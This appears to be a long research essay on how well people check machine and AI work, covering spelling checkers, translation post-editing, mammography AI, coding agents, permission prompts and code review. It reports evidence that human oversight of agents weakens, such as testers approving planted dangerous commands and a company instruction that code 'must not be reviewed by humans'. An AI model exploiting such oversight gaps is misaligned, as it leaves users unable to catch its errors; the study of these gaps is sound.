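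A second look helps only if it can catch what the first missed. If a person misses each error 30% of the time at random, they will miss 30% × 30%, or 9%, of the errors after two independent looks. If they miss the same errors every time, they will still miss 30%. *Errors in visual search* reports that misses seem almost entirely random when targets are clearly visible, but people tend to miss the same targets repeatedly when they are hard to see. Rereading should therefore catch many typing errors, but fewer of the mistakes that the reader doesn't recognise as mistakes.

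Like Mackworth's clock test, these experiments have no manual condition. They show that people check less well when errors are rare, but not that people would have done better by producing the work themselves.

### A spelling checker that made good editors worse

In 2005, Dennis Galletta and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh published an experiment that did include a manual condition. They asked 65 students to edit a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed, and five correct passages that it wrongly flagged. One of the missed errors was "role-out" in place of "roll-out". The researchers divided the students into a stronger and a weaker group by their verbal scores on university admissions tests.

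With the checker, both groups corrected more of the errors it flagged, and the weaker students improved enough to match the stronger ones.

On errors the checker missed, the stronger students did best without it. With it on, they left nearly twice as many of these errors uncorrected and did no better than the weaker students. Both groups also introduced more errors into correct passages when the checker flagged them. For example, Word flags "Multiple regression was run" and suggests "regressions". If the writer accepts, Word then flags "was". The final sentence is grammatical but describes several analyses instead of one.

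The San Mateo Daily Journal reported average total errors for the 33 undergraduates:

| Verbal scores | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 errors | 16 errors |
| Lower | 12.3 errors | 17 errors |

The letter contained only 15 test items, so the averages of 16 and 17 must include something else, perhaps new mistakes that the students introduced.

The experiment is good evidence that people can catch fewer errors when a machine helps them, even when the work stays in front of them. Fatigue is an unlikely reason, because editing one letter does not take long. The stronger students had not lost any skill either, since similar students found more of the same errors without the checker. They probably searched less carefully where there were no coloured lines. The display may have encouraged this, because the checker leaves both correct sentences and errors it can't detect unmarked.

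Saving effort is a weaker justification for the students' changes to correct passages, because they could have left those passages alone. But a writer who is unsure of a grammatical rule may reasonably defer to software that is usually right, and more time would help only if the writer used it to look up the rule.

Because of the mix of errors in the letter, the result is only limited evidence about ordinary use. A checker that finds 90% of errors and seldom flags correct text could improve the finished letter even if its users behaved like these students. Word fell far short of that standard for grammar. According to an earlier analysis by Kies, it detected only six of the 20 most common grammatical errors, and two of its six suggestions were wrong.

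### Translators who correct a machine's draft

Translators call it post-editing when they correct a machine's draft. It is a useful test because researchers often compare it with translating from scratch, and most of these comparisons favour post-editing.

In *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (2013), Green, Heer and Manning compared post-editing, or correcting a machine translation, with translating from scratch. Post-editing took less time and produced better translations from English into all three languages tested: Arabic, French and German. In a 2018 study by Toral, Wieling and Way, professional translators translated parts of an English novel into Catalan. They were 36% more productive when they started from the output of a neural machine translation system. They also paused 42% less often than when translating from scratch, but their pauses were 25% longer,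 perhaps because they had less to type and more to read and judge.

How much time post-editing saves depends on the language and the translation system. In *DivEMT* (Sarti and colleagues, 2022), professionals translated the same English texts into six languages, including Arabic, Dutch and Vietnamese, either from scratch or by post-editing machine translations. Post-editing was consistently faster, but by very different amounts.

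These studies are evidence against any general claim that checking a machine's work is harder than doing it. But they mostly measure the quality of the finished translation and the time it took, not the share of the machine's errors that the translator caught. If the machine made few errors, the translation could be good even if the translator caught few of them.

Post-editing can also make translations worse in ways that error counts don't measure. In *Post-editese* (2019), Toral compared post-edited translations with translations from scratch in three collections of texts. The post-edited ones used simpler and more conventional language and stayed closer to the patterns of the original language. In *Creativity in translation* (2022), Guerberof-Arenas and Toral studied translations of a Kurt Vonnegut story into Catalan and Dutch. Reviewers judged the translations from scratch most creative,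 the post-edited ones less so, and the raw machine output least.

A translator who starts with an empty page has to think of a way to phrase each sentence, and may consider several. A post-editor, who corrects a machine's translation, can just ask whether the sentence on the screen is wrong. A clumsy but accurate sentence passes that test, and the post-editor has no better version to compare it with. Extra time would help a post-editor who is hurrying, but not one who is satisfied with the machine's version. Clumsy sentences hardly matter in a washing-machine manual, but in a novel they may matter more than the occasional mistranslation.

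Norman's remedy would be for the machine to show where its draft is doubtful. *QE4PE* (Sarti and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 42 professional post-editors working from English into Italian and Dutch. Some saw highlights on words likely to be wrong, and others saw none. How useful the highlights were depended on the type of text, the language and the editor's speed. Highlights derived from other translators' corrections had only a modest advantage over automatic ones, so better error detection alone may not make highlights much more useful. Everyone in the study post-edited, so it doesn't show how post-editing, with or without highlights, compares with translating from scratch.

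### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

A mammogram stays on the screen like a page of text, but what it shows is much less certain. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the right category:

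| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), radiologists also spent less time on each mammogram as the session went on. They may have come to trust the suggestions or got used to the software.

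The radiologists never read these mammograms without a suggestion, so the study can't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The 12 mammograms may also have been harder than the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the results are better evidence about how people respond to supposed AI advice than about any real product.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison between supervising the task and doing it alone. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. Of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the typical reader found about ten (71%) alone but only five or six (39%) with the AI.

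However, the readers did not always follow the AI's marks. On 14 healthy mammograms where the AI raised a false alarm, they were right 39% of the time with it and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, in which the AI's marks had scores of only 10% and 35% for suspicion of cancer. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them despite the marks.

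In both sets of cases, readers became less willing to call a mammogram suspicious. In signal detection terms, they may have set a stricter threshold rather than failed to see the cancers. The eye-tracking results fit this explanation. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 places a second with the AI and 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections, although readers could have looked in the wrong places.

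The study was small, and everyone read without AI first, so order or memory could have affected the results. But readers spent a median of only 25 seconds on cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. If they were free to look longer, they evidently did not see the lack of marks as a reason to.

AI marks can also direct attention well. In an experiment described in RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They were more accurate with AI support, and there was no evidence of a difference in reading time. With AI, they spent more of that time on areas that contained lesions.

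### Why the Swedish trial had better results

In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI support improved breast screening while reducing radiologists' workload. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The trial therefore compared AI-supported work with manual work under real working conditions, which most studies of supervision don't do.

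Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* adds that false positives did not increase.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and either before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

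| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* overstates the first result. The difference was about 11 cancers between groups of some 53,000 women each, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI support was not much worse. The evidence that screening with AI found a larger share of cancers is stronger, because chance alone is unlikely to explain that difference.

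How the work was divided probably explains part of the contrast with the experiments on wrong suggestions. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the supposed AI answered the same question as the radiologist, and its answer was already on the screen. In MASAI, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas, but the main effect of a wrong low score was that one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two.

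Sorting the mammograms also concentrated the likely cancers in one group. Radiologists would find cancer more often in that group, which might have weakened the low-prevalence effect, but the trial did not test this.

The larger difference is in how often the AI was wrong. MASAI's radiologists might also have overlooked cancers because the AI gave them low scores, but the trial's totals would hide this if the AI helped them find enough others. Let g be the gain in detection on cancers that the AI marks, and l the loss on cancers that it misses. If the AI misses a share x of all cancers, it improves overall detection when (1 − x) × g is greater than x × l, or

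x < g/(g + l)

Suppose the AI raises radiologists' detection rate from 80% to 95% (invented numbers) for cancers it marks and lowers it from 71% to 39%, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment, for cancers it misses. The gain, g, is then 15 points and the loss, l, is 32, so the AI helps overall if it misses less than about 32% of cancers. If it misses 10%, overall detection rises from 79% to 89%, even though radiologists become much worse at catching its mistakes. Taib and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, and the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35%, so even a generous 15-point gain would not have made it helpful overall.

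### An experiment on time alone

The spelling-checker and mammography studies show that people can catch fewer errors with a machine's help than without it, even when the text or image doesn't change while they check it. But none of the studies varied how much time people had, so they don't show how much worse a deadline makes the problem or whether unlimited time would remove it.

A version of the spelling-checker experiment could answer this. Researchers would give everyone the same text containing errors and randomly assign them to four groups: with a checker and a deadline, with only a checker, with only a deadline, or with neither. People without a deadline could put the text aside, reread it the next day and undo any change. The main measure would be the share of errors people found among those the checker misses.

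Suppose that under the deadline, people find 50% of these errors without the checker and 25% with it. If lack of time causes the difference, both groups might find about 80% when they have as long as they like. If the checker makes people search less carefully however much time they have, they might find 80% without it and 40% with it. More time would then help both groups, but the people with the checker would still miss more errors.

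The researchers would also have to make sure nobody gained by finishing early. If people could go home as soon as they finished, even the groups without a deadline would have a reason to hurry. Recording how long people spent on each paragraph would show whether those with the checker left time unused or looked carefully and still missed the errors. The researchers could require another group to keep each page open for a minimum time, but research on visual search suggests that some people would just wait.

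Mammography would be a less practical place to start. About three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. If four do and the AI misses a fifth of the cancers, a radiologist would have to read 12,500 mammograms to see ten cancers that the AI had missed. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 104 hours per radiologist for each condition. Adding more missed cancers would shorten the experiment, but it would also make the AI's errors more common, and people may overlook them partly because they are rare.

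## How well do people check the work of AI assistants and coding agents?

Someone who asks an AI assistant for a report or a program has to decide whether the finished work is right. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) argues that this repeats the problems Bainbridge described in industrial plants, because users switch from producing the work to evaluating it.

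"Ironies of Generative AI" describes four ways users lose time. They have to evaluate output they did not produce, reorganise their work around new jobs such as writing prompts, and deal with suggestions that interrupt them. The AI also tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder.

The shift to evaluating output matters most for supervision. Several of the reviewed studies tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type. One programmer said errors were harder to see in generated code because they understood it less well than their own. Others had no sense of where a bug might be and ended up rewriting the code or giving up on it. When shown many suggestions at once, people scanned them for familiar keywords and structures.

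Two studies compare supervising a task with something close to doing it. Vaithilingam and colleagues gave some programmers Copilot and others ordinary autocomplete. The Copilot users failed to finish their tasks more often, and were no faster when they did finish. In the other study, air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better without automation than with unreliable automation.

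The rest of the case is mostly an analogy. The Copilot studies tested tools that offered code for a programmer to accept or reject, whereas a coding agent can plan a change, edit several files and run tests before its user looks at anything. The analogy should therefore fit agents better than it fitted Copilot, although users of agents still do some of the work themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how to do it. An AI system classified the decisions, so the figures are rough. They suggest that users usually know what they asked for, but have to check many choices they did not make.

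### Faster writers and slower programmers

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 444 professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and independent evaluators rated their work 18% higher, according to MIT Economics' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*.

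The experiment compared working with and without AI, and any time people spent checking the drafts did not cancel out the gain from using it. But like most of the post-editing studies, it measured the finished text rather than the share of errors people caught. It therefore shows that people can do better with AI, not that they check its work well.

Two years later, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for experienced programmers. It studied 16 developers working on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI on each of 246 tasks. Developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

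The slowdown covers the whole job, including writing prompts and waiting, so it doesn't measure how much time the developers spent checking. They also knew their projects unusually well, which made working by hand quick. The trial does show that skilled people can lose time with an AI tool without realising it, so staff may be confident but wrong when an employer asks them whether checking is worth the trouble.

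The tools have improved since then. METR (2026), the AI evaluation organisation that ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Time with AI, compared with no AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, later | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
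| Newly recruited developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR calls the newer figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current agents. Trials that require some work to be done without AI are also getting harder to run, because the people who rely most on AI refuse to join them.

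### Thirty-six programmers and their silent defects

None of these trials counted the errors that people missed. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) counted them in *Looks Fine to Me* by planting errors in a coding agent's work. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with the agent. Its code was correct in two tasks and had a silent defect in two others. In the remaining two, it had a visible failure, with a failed check and a comment explaining the problem.

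The code had to pass automatic checks before participants could hand it in. The researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions, and they moved on when they were satisfied.

The agent's code passed the checks in two tasks despite containing errors. In one, it totalled gym members' bills but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In the other, it combined overlapping classes in a timetable but also merged back-to-back classes in the same room.

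Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, a catch rate of 39%, with one result missing. The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refunds, but only one of 12 fixed the timetable. A different set of six tasks could easily have produced an average of 20% or 60%.

The researchers traced how far each person got:

| What happened | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
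| Checked in a general way that did not expose the defect | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Almost everyone checked the agent's work. The largest group of misses came from people who reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own code. Neither check could have revealed a mistake with refunds, even though both feel like supervision. A person could find such a mistake by charging a member, refunding the same amount, and seeing whether the total came to zero.

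In the ten cases where people tested for the wrong problem or misread the right evidence, they were trying but did not know what to look for, so inattention is a poor explanation. Someone writing the billing code by hand would have had to think about how to handle refunds. This fits the view that people lose track of what matters in a task when they stop doing it themselves. But one participant said they put in less effort than they would have for something serious because the tasks felt low-stakes, which gives some support to the view that people sensibly check less when less is at stake.

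More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People may get used to working with agents without getting better at catching the agents' mistakes.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so it would be almost no help in deciding whether to keep checking. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide. Participants who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves about 0.9 points more thorough on the one they caught.

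They also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 when they missed the defect. Part of the difference is time spent fixing the defect and testing the repair after finding it. The study doesn't show how large that part is, so the averages don't establish that spending longer on checking would catch more errors.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

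When a silent defect came in the task right after the agent had visibly failed, participants caught 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they caught one of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful and that a single success makes them less careful again. They call the evidence suggestive because only six people were in the group with a correct task in between.

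The drop to 9% is also larger than fading suspicion would explain. If suspicion had simply worn off, people should have returned to their usual catch rate, which was 39% in tasks before the visible failure. A reassuring success could explain the whole drop only if it left people much less careful than if they had never seen the agent fail. Chance is a more likely explanation for at least part of it.

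Across all tasks after a visible failure, the catch rate was 40%, almost the same as before it. (The two groups add up to 13 catches out of 35, while 40% implies 14, so one of the published figures is slightly off.) The comparison is also imprecise because participants did two rounds of three tasks in the same order, so half of the tasks counted as "before" came after a visible failure in the first round.

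Participants improved more clearly between rounds. They caught 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. They recognised more of the defects without checking more often. Learning that they had missed something may have taught them what kind of mistake to expect. But everyone saw their results, so practice could also explain the gain.

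### Would they have made the same mistakes by hand?

The experiment shows that people miss most silent defects in this kind of code, but it doesn't show that checking is harder than programming, because nobody in it wrote the six functions without the agent. The timetable defect is a "less than or equal to" where the code needs "less than", a mistake that many people make themselves. If 11 out of 12 would have made it when writing the code by hand, then checking the agent's version left them no worse off.

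The catch rate also doesn't show whether people would produce better code alone. By the break-even calculation, a supervisor who catches 39% of errors ends up with fewer than someone working by hand if the agent's rate of silent defects is less than about 1.65 times the person's own error rate. Suppose people get 10% of such functions wrong by hand. If the agent gets 15% wrong, about 9% are still wrong after supervision, slightly fewer than by hand. If it gets 20% wrong, about 12% are still wrong, which is more than by hand. The researchers set the agent's error rate in the experiment, so the results can't show whether a real agent's rate is below the break-even point.

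A trial comparing checking code with writing it would give all programmers the same tasks and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would write the code by hand. Another would stay with the agent while it worked and then check the result. The third would do something else while the agent worked and then check the result, as many users of agents do in practice. METR lists fixed tasks among its options for future research, though to measure speed rather than missed errors.

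The researchers would then run a full set of hidden tests to count how many finished programs broke the same requirement as the agent's. If 60% of the checked programs broke it, but only 40% of the handwritten ones, checking would be harder than doing, at least for avoiding that mistake. The researchers would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, if each person encountered one defective program. They should also record the total time and any other errors, because people writing by hand will make mistakes that the agent did not.

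Most of the programs given to checkers should be correct. In the experiment with planted defects, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, which may be a higher rate than real agents produce. People might catch a smaller share of defects when defects are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Including correct programs would also show how often checkers damage good code.

### Approving automatically and interrupting more

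Outside the laboratory, researchers can see what users do but not which errors they miss. Until August 2026, when Anthropic began to replace these prompts with an automatic check on several of its plans, Claude Code asked by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could also choose to let it approve actions automatically. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also became more common. New users stopped the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is the work an agent does between one instruction and its next stop.)

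Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users supervise more efficiently, since most steps are harmless.

The less flattering reading is that experienced users have stopped checking every action and do very little checking in its place. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same figures under a heading that says experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

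A turn can also contain more work for some users than for others. In Anthropic's later analysis, each prompt led to about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If the same were true of new and long-standing users, new users would interrupt once in about 100 actions and experienced users once in about 133, so the increase in interruptions would disappear. This is only a rough check, because expertise in a task is not the same as experience with the tool, but it shows how much the result depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action.

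Users interrupt agents for many reasons other than catching errors. In a large sample of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. We can't test either reading of the trend without knowing how many mistakes users missed.

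Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. This rate alone does not show whether users are careless, because a perfect supervisor would also accept every prompt if every command were safe.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the commands but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they evidently don't click "yes" to everything. Reviewing a plan is a better use of their attention, since it comes before the work and concerns what they want, which they know better than the agent does. A single command is usually routine and may be hard to understand out of context.

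Anthropic had a research company test whether 1,053 paid testers would notice a dangerous command while doing coding work. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 93%. The decline could occur because attention fails over time, or because people learn from dozens of harmless prompts that reading them is a waste of effort. It could also occur because the testers who clicked fastest reached the most prompts.

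The testers may have caught few destructive commands partly because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing they cared about to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that people do badly, because it published the study to support replacing most of these approval prompts with an automatic check. The study did not test people working without an agent, and a useful comparison of that kind is hard to imagine, because few programmers would type an obviously destructive command themselves. In this narrow case, approving an agent's actions is therefore probably riskier than doing the work by hand.

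### More code than reviewers can read

In a software company, the person who instructs an agent often shares the job of supervising it with colleagues. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before the changes become part of the shared code. With an agent, a pull request takes less work to write, but reading it takes as much work as before.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

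| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target. Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

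The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have spread a fixed amount of careful attention over more code, rather than become lazier. They may have closely read the changes they approved without comment, but they probably could not have read twice as much code with the same care unless they spent much more time on it.

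Changes that the company attributed to AI also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than comparable changes by the same authors. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues think the delay comes more from a shortage of reviewers than from poor code.

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is some reassurance that quality did not collapse. It is weaker evidence about silent defects, because someone has to notice a problem before reversing the change that caused it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and difficulties with maintaining the code. Their study also covers a single firm with generous AI budgets, and developers chose when to start using AI.

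It also does not compare checking code with writing it. These reviewers were already checking other people's code before the agents arrived. Afterwards, they had more code to check and its nominal authors understood it less well, so reviewers could no longer assume that at least one person had thought through every line.

Records from open-source projects also show little review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects, though somebody may have read them without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in AI research and development projects reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of other changes, with a typical gap of about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures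 by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how people treat AI's work.

The same analysis found much less review for a group it calls "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many agents. People reviewed fewer than 30% of this group's changes. But the rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

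Some companies have concluded that human review is the obstacle. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that one of them, StrongDM, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that a person must remain responsible for every change. The evidence from the company with the doubled target suggests that people may instead formally approve far more code than they have time to understand, which neither side is asking for.

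### Returning to work that an agent has finished

Users often do something else while an agent works. In Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews, some participants said they gave an agent a task and came back only to inspect the result, and one watched YouTube in the meantime. Developers in METR's second trial worked on unrelated tasks while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

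Leaving a task and returning to it adds work that isn't counted in the time a check takes, because the user has to remember what they asked for, what they had already ruled out and what they meant to test. Simkute and colleagues list interruptions among the main ways generative AI wastes time, and report that long suggestions break programmers' concentration. A developer with several agents stops other work every time one finishes.

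In Anthropic's data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is hardly enough time for the user to start anything useful while waiting. But by early 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and in that time a user could get absorbed in another problem and forget the details of the first.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the cost of returning limits the number of agents one person can supervise. Let w be the minutes an agent works before it needs attention, c the minutes a proper check takes, and r the minutes the person needs to pick up the thread. While one agent works, the person can attend to w/(c + r) others, so the number of agents they can keep busy is

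1 + w/(c + r)

Suppose each agent works for 30 minutes at a time and a person takes five minutes to check its work. If the person could start each check immediately, they could keep seven agents busy and complete 12 checks an hour. If they first need five minutes to remember what they were doing, they spend half their working time remembering, and can keep only four agents busy and complete six checks an hour.

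Someone who runs seven agents because the first calculation looked correct can either let finished work wait, which leaves agents idle, or shorten the checks. With seven agents, they have five minutes for each visit. If they need all five to remember what the agent was doing, they have no time left to check its work.

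## How should an AI assistant share work with its user?

A user who can't check everything an assistant does has to decide which parts of a task to do, which to check and which to leave alone. The design of the assistant makes much of that decision in advance. Four designs divide the work differently, and each answers a different explanation of why people miss a machine's errors:

| Design | Explanation it answers | Main weakness |
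|---|---|---|
| The person works first and the assistant criticises | People lose the picture and the skill | It saves little or no time |
| The assistant drafts and the person edits | Attention fails when little happens | People overlook what the draft leaves out |
| The assistant asks for approval of each step | Machines don't report what they are doing | People stop reading the requests |
| The assistant does the whole task and agreed tests judge it | People sensibly watch a reliable machine less | Tests miss what nobody thought of testing |

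### The person works first

An assistant can wait until a lawyer has drafted a clause, or a radiologist has read a scan, before pointing out possible mistakes. By then the person has done the thinking that a supervisor can skip. They know what the work is meant to achieve, have their own answer to compare with the assistant's, and stay in practice. This order suits important judgements that are hard to check afterwards. The doctors in Campagner and colleagues' reanalysis worked this way, and their accuracy improved.

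The obvious drawback is that the assistant's criticism takes time to deal with. If a report takes an hour to write and the criticism takes ten minutes to read and answer, the report has fewer mistakes but takes ten minutes longer.

People may also ignore good criticism. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos. Some of the outputs contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 55% of the errors when the AI's rating was off by four points, but only 29% when it was off by two. They rarely changed their own ratings, whatever they thought of the AI's. This reluctance protects people from bad advice but also keeps them from benefiting from good advice. When the AI was right, the experts made a useful change in only 16% of cases, although some of their ratings may not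 have needed one.

In the spelling-checker experiment, good editors missed more errors when the software marked the text for them. An assistant that comments while someone is still writing could have the same effect, so it would be safer to hold the comments until the person has finished revising.

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people think before they can continue, for example by hiding the AI's advice until they have made their own decision. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such features reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people often found the most effective versions frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A company that chooses features by user ratings would therefore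 probably remove the most effective ones.

The benefit also doesn't extend to every decision. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

### The assistant drafts and the person edits

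Editing gives people something to do every few seconds, so their attention should wander less than if they were watching a machine work. Correcting machine translations, known as post-editing, is the best case, because it usually saves time and the result is often as good as a translation from scratch. Having a person edit a machine's draft works well when the errors are visible on the page and the editor could have written the text themselves.

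Editing an assistant's draft works less well when the draft has left something out, because an editor reads what is there. If an assistant summarises a contract and omits the penalty clause, the user has no wrong sentence to correct.

Many assistants explain their changes, which can make people more willing to accept wrong ones. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance across five studies with 731 people only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Suppose an assistant changes "12%" to "15%" in a report. If it links to the table row containing the new figure, the user can check it in a few seconds, whereas a paragraph of justification gives them more to read and they still have to find the source.

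Even with good links, a user may not have time to check every change properly. Suppose an assistant makes 300 changes to a long report and six of them are wrong (the numbers are invented). The user could check them all quickly, or check only the 40 that touch figures, names or claims, which contain five of the six errors:

| | Check all 300 | Check only the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per change | 10 seconds | 1 minute |
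| Total time | 50 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Share of checked changes that are wrong | 2% | 12.5% |
| Errors left if every check is perfect | 0 | 1 |
| Errors left if a quick check catches 40% and a slow one 80% | 3.6 | 2 |

When an AI assistant edits a document, the user may not check a change that looks like a matter of style but alters what a sentence means, such as moving the word "only".

If the quick check catches a share a of the errors it covers, and the slow check a share b, the user catches 6a errors by checking everything and 5b by checking the 40. The shorter list is better when

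b > 1.2a

If a ten-second check catches 40% of errors, a one-minute check of the 40 listed changes has to catch more than 48% of the errors among them to do better, which seems likely for figures that the user has to look up. But if the ten-second check catches more than 83%, it will find more errors on average than even a perfect check of the list, which misses one error. The shorter list should also weaken the low-prevalence effect, since one change in eight is wrong instead of one in 50.

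The user could use the ten minutes saved to check ten of the other 260 changes, chosen at random. This has only a 4% chance of finding the sixth error. The checks are more useful for showing over time whether the sorting works. If they found no errors in 30 reports, the user could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the supposedly minor changes are wrong.

A simple program can pick out changes to figures, and most changes to names, but someone has to judge which changes affect a claim. If the assistant judges this, a misreading that caused a bad change could also lead it to label the change as minor. The user could also ask for fewer changes. If most of the 260 are matters of taste, the report may not need them.

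### The assistant asks for approval

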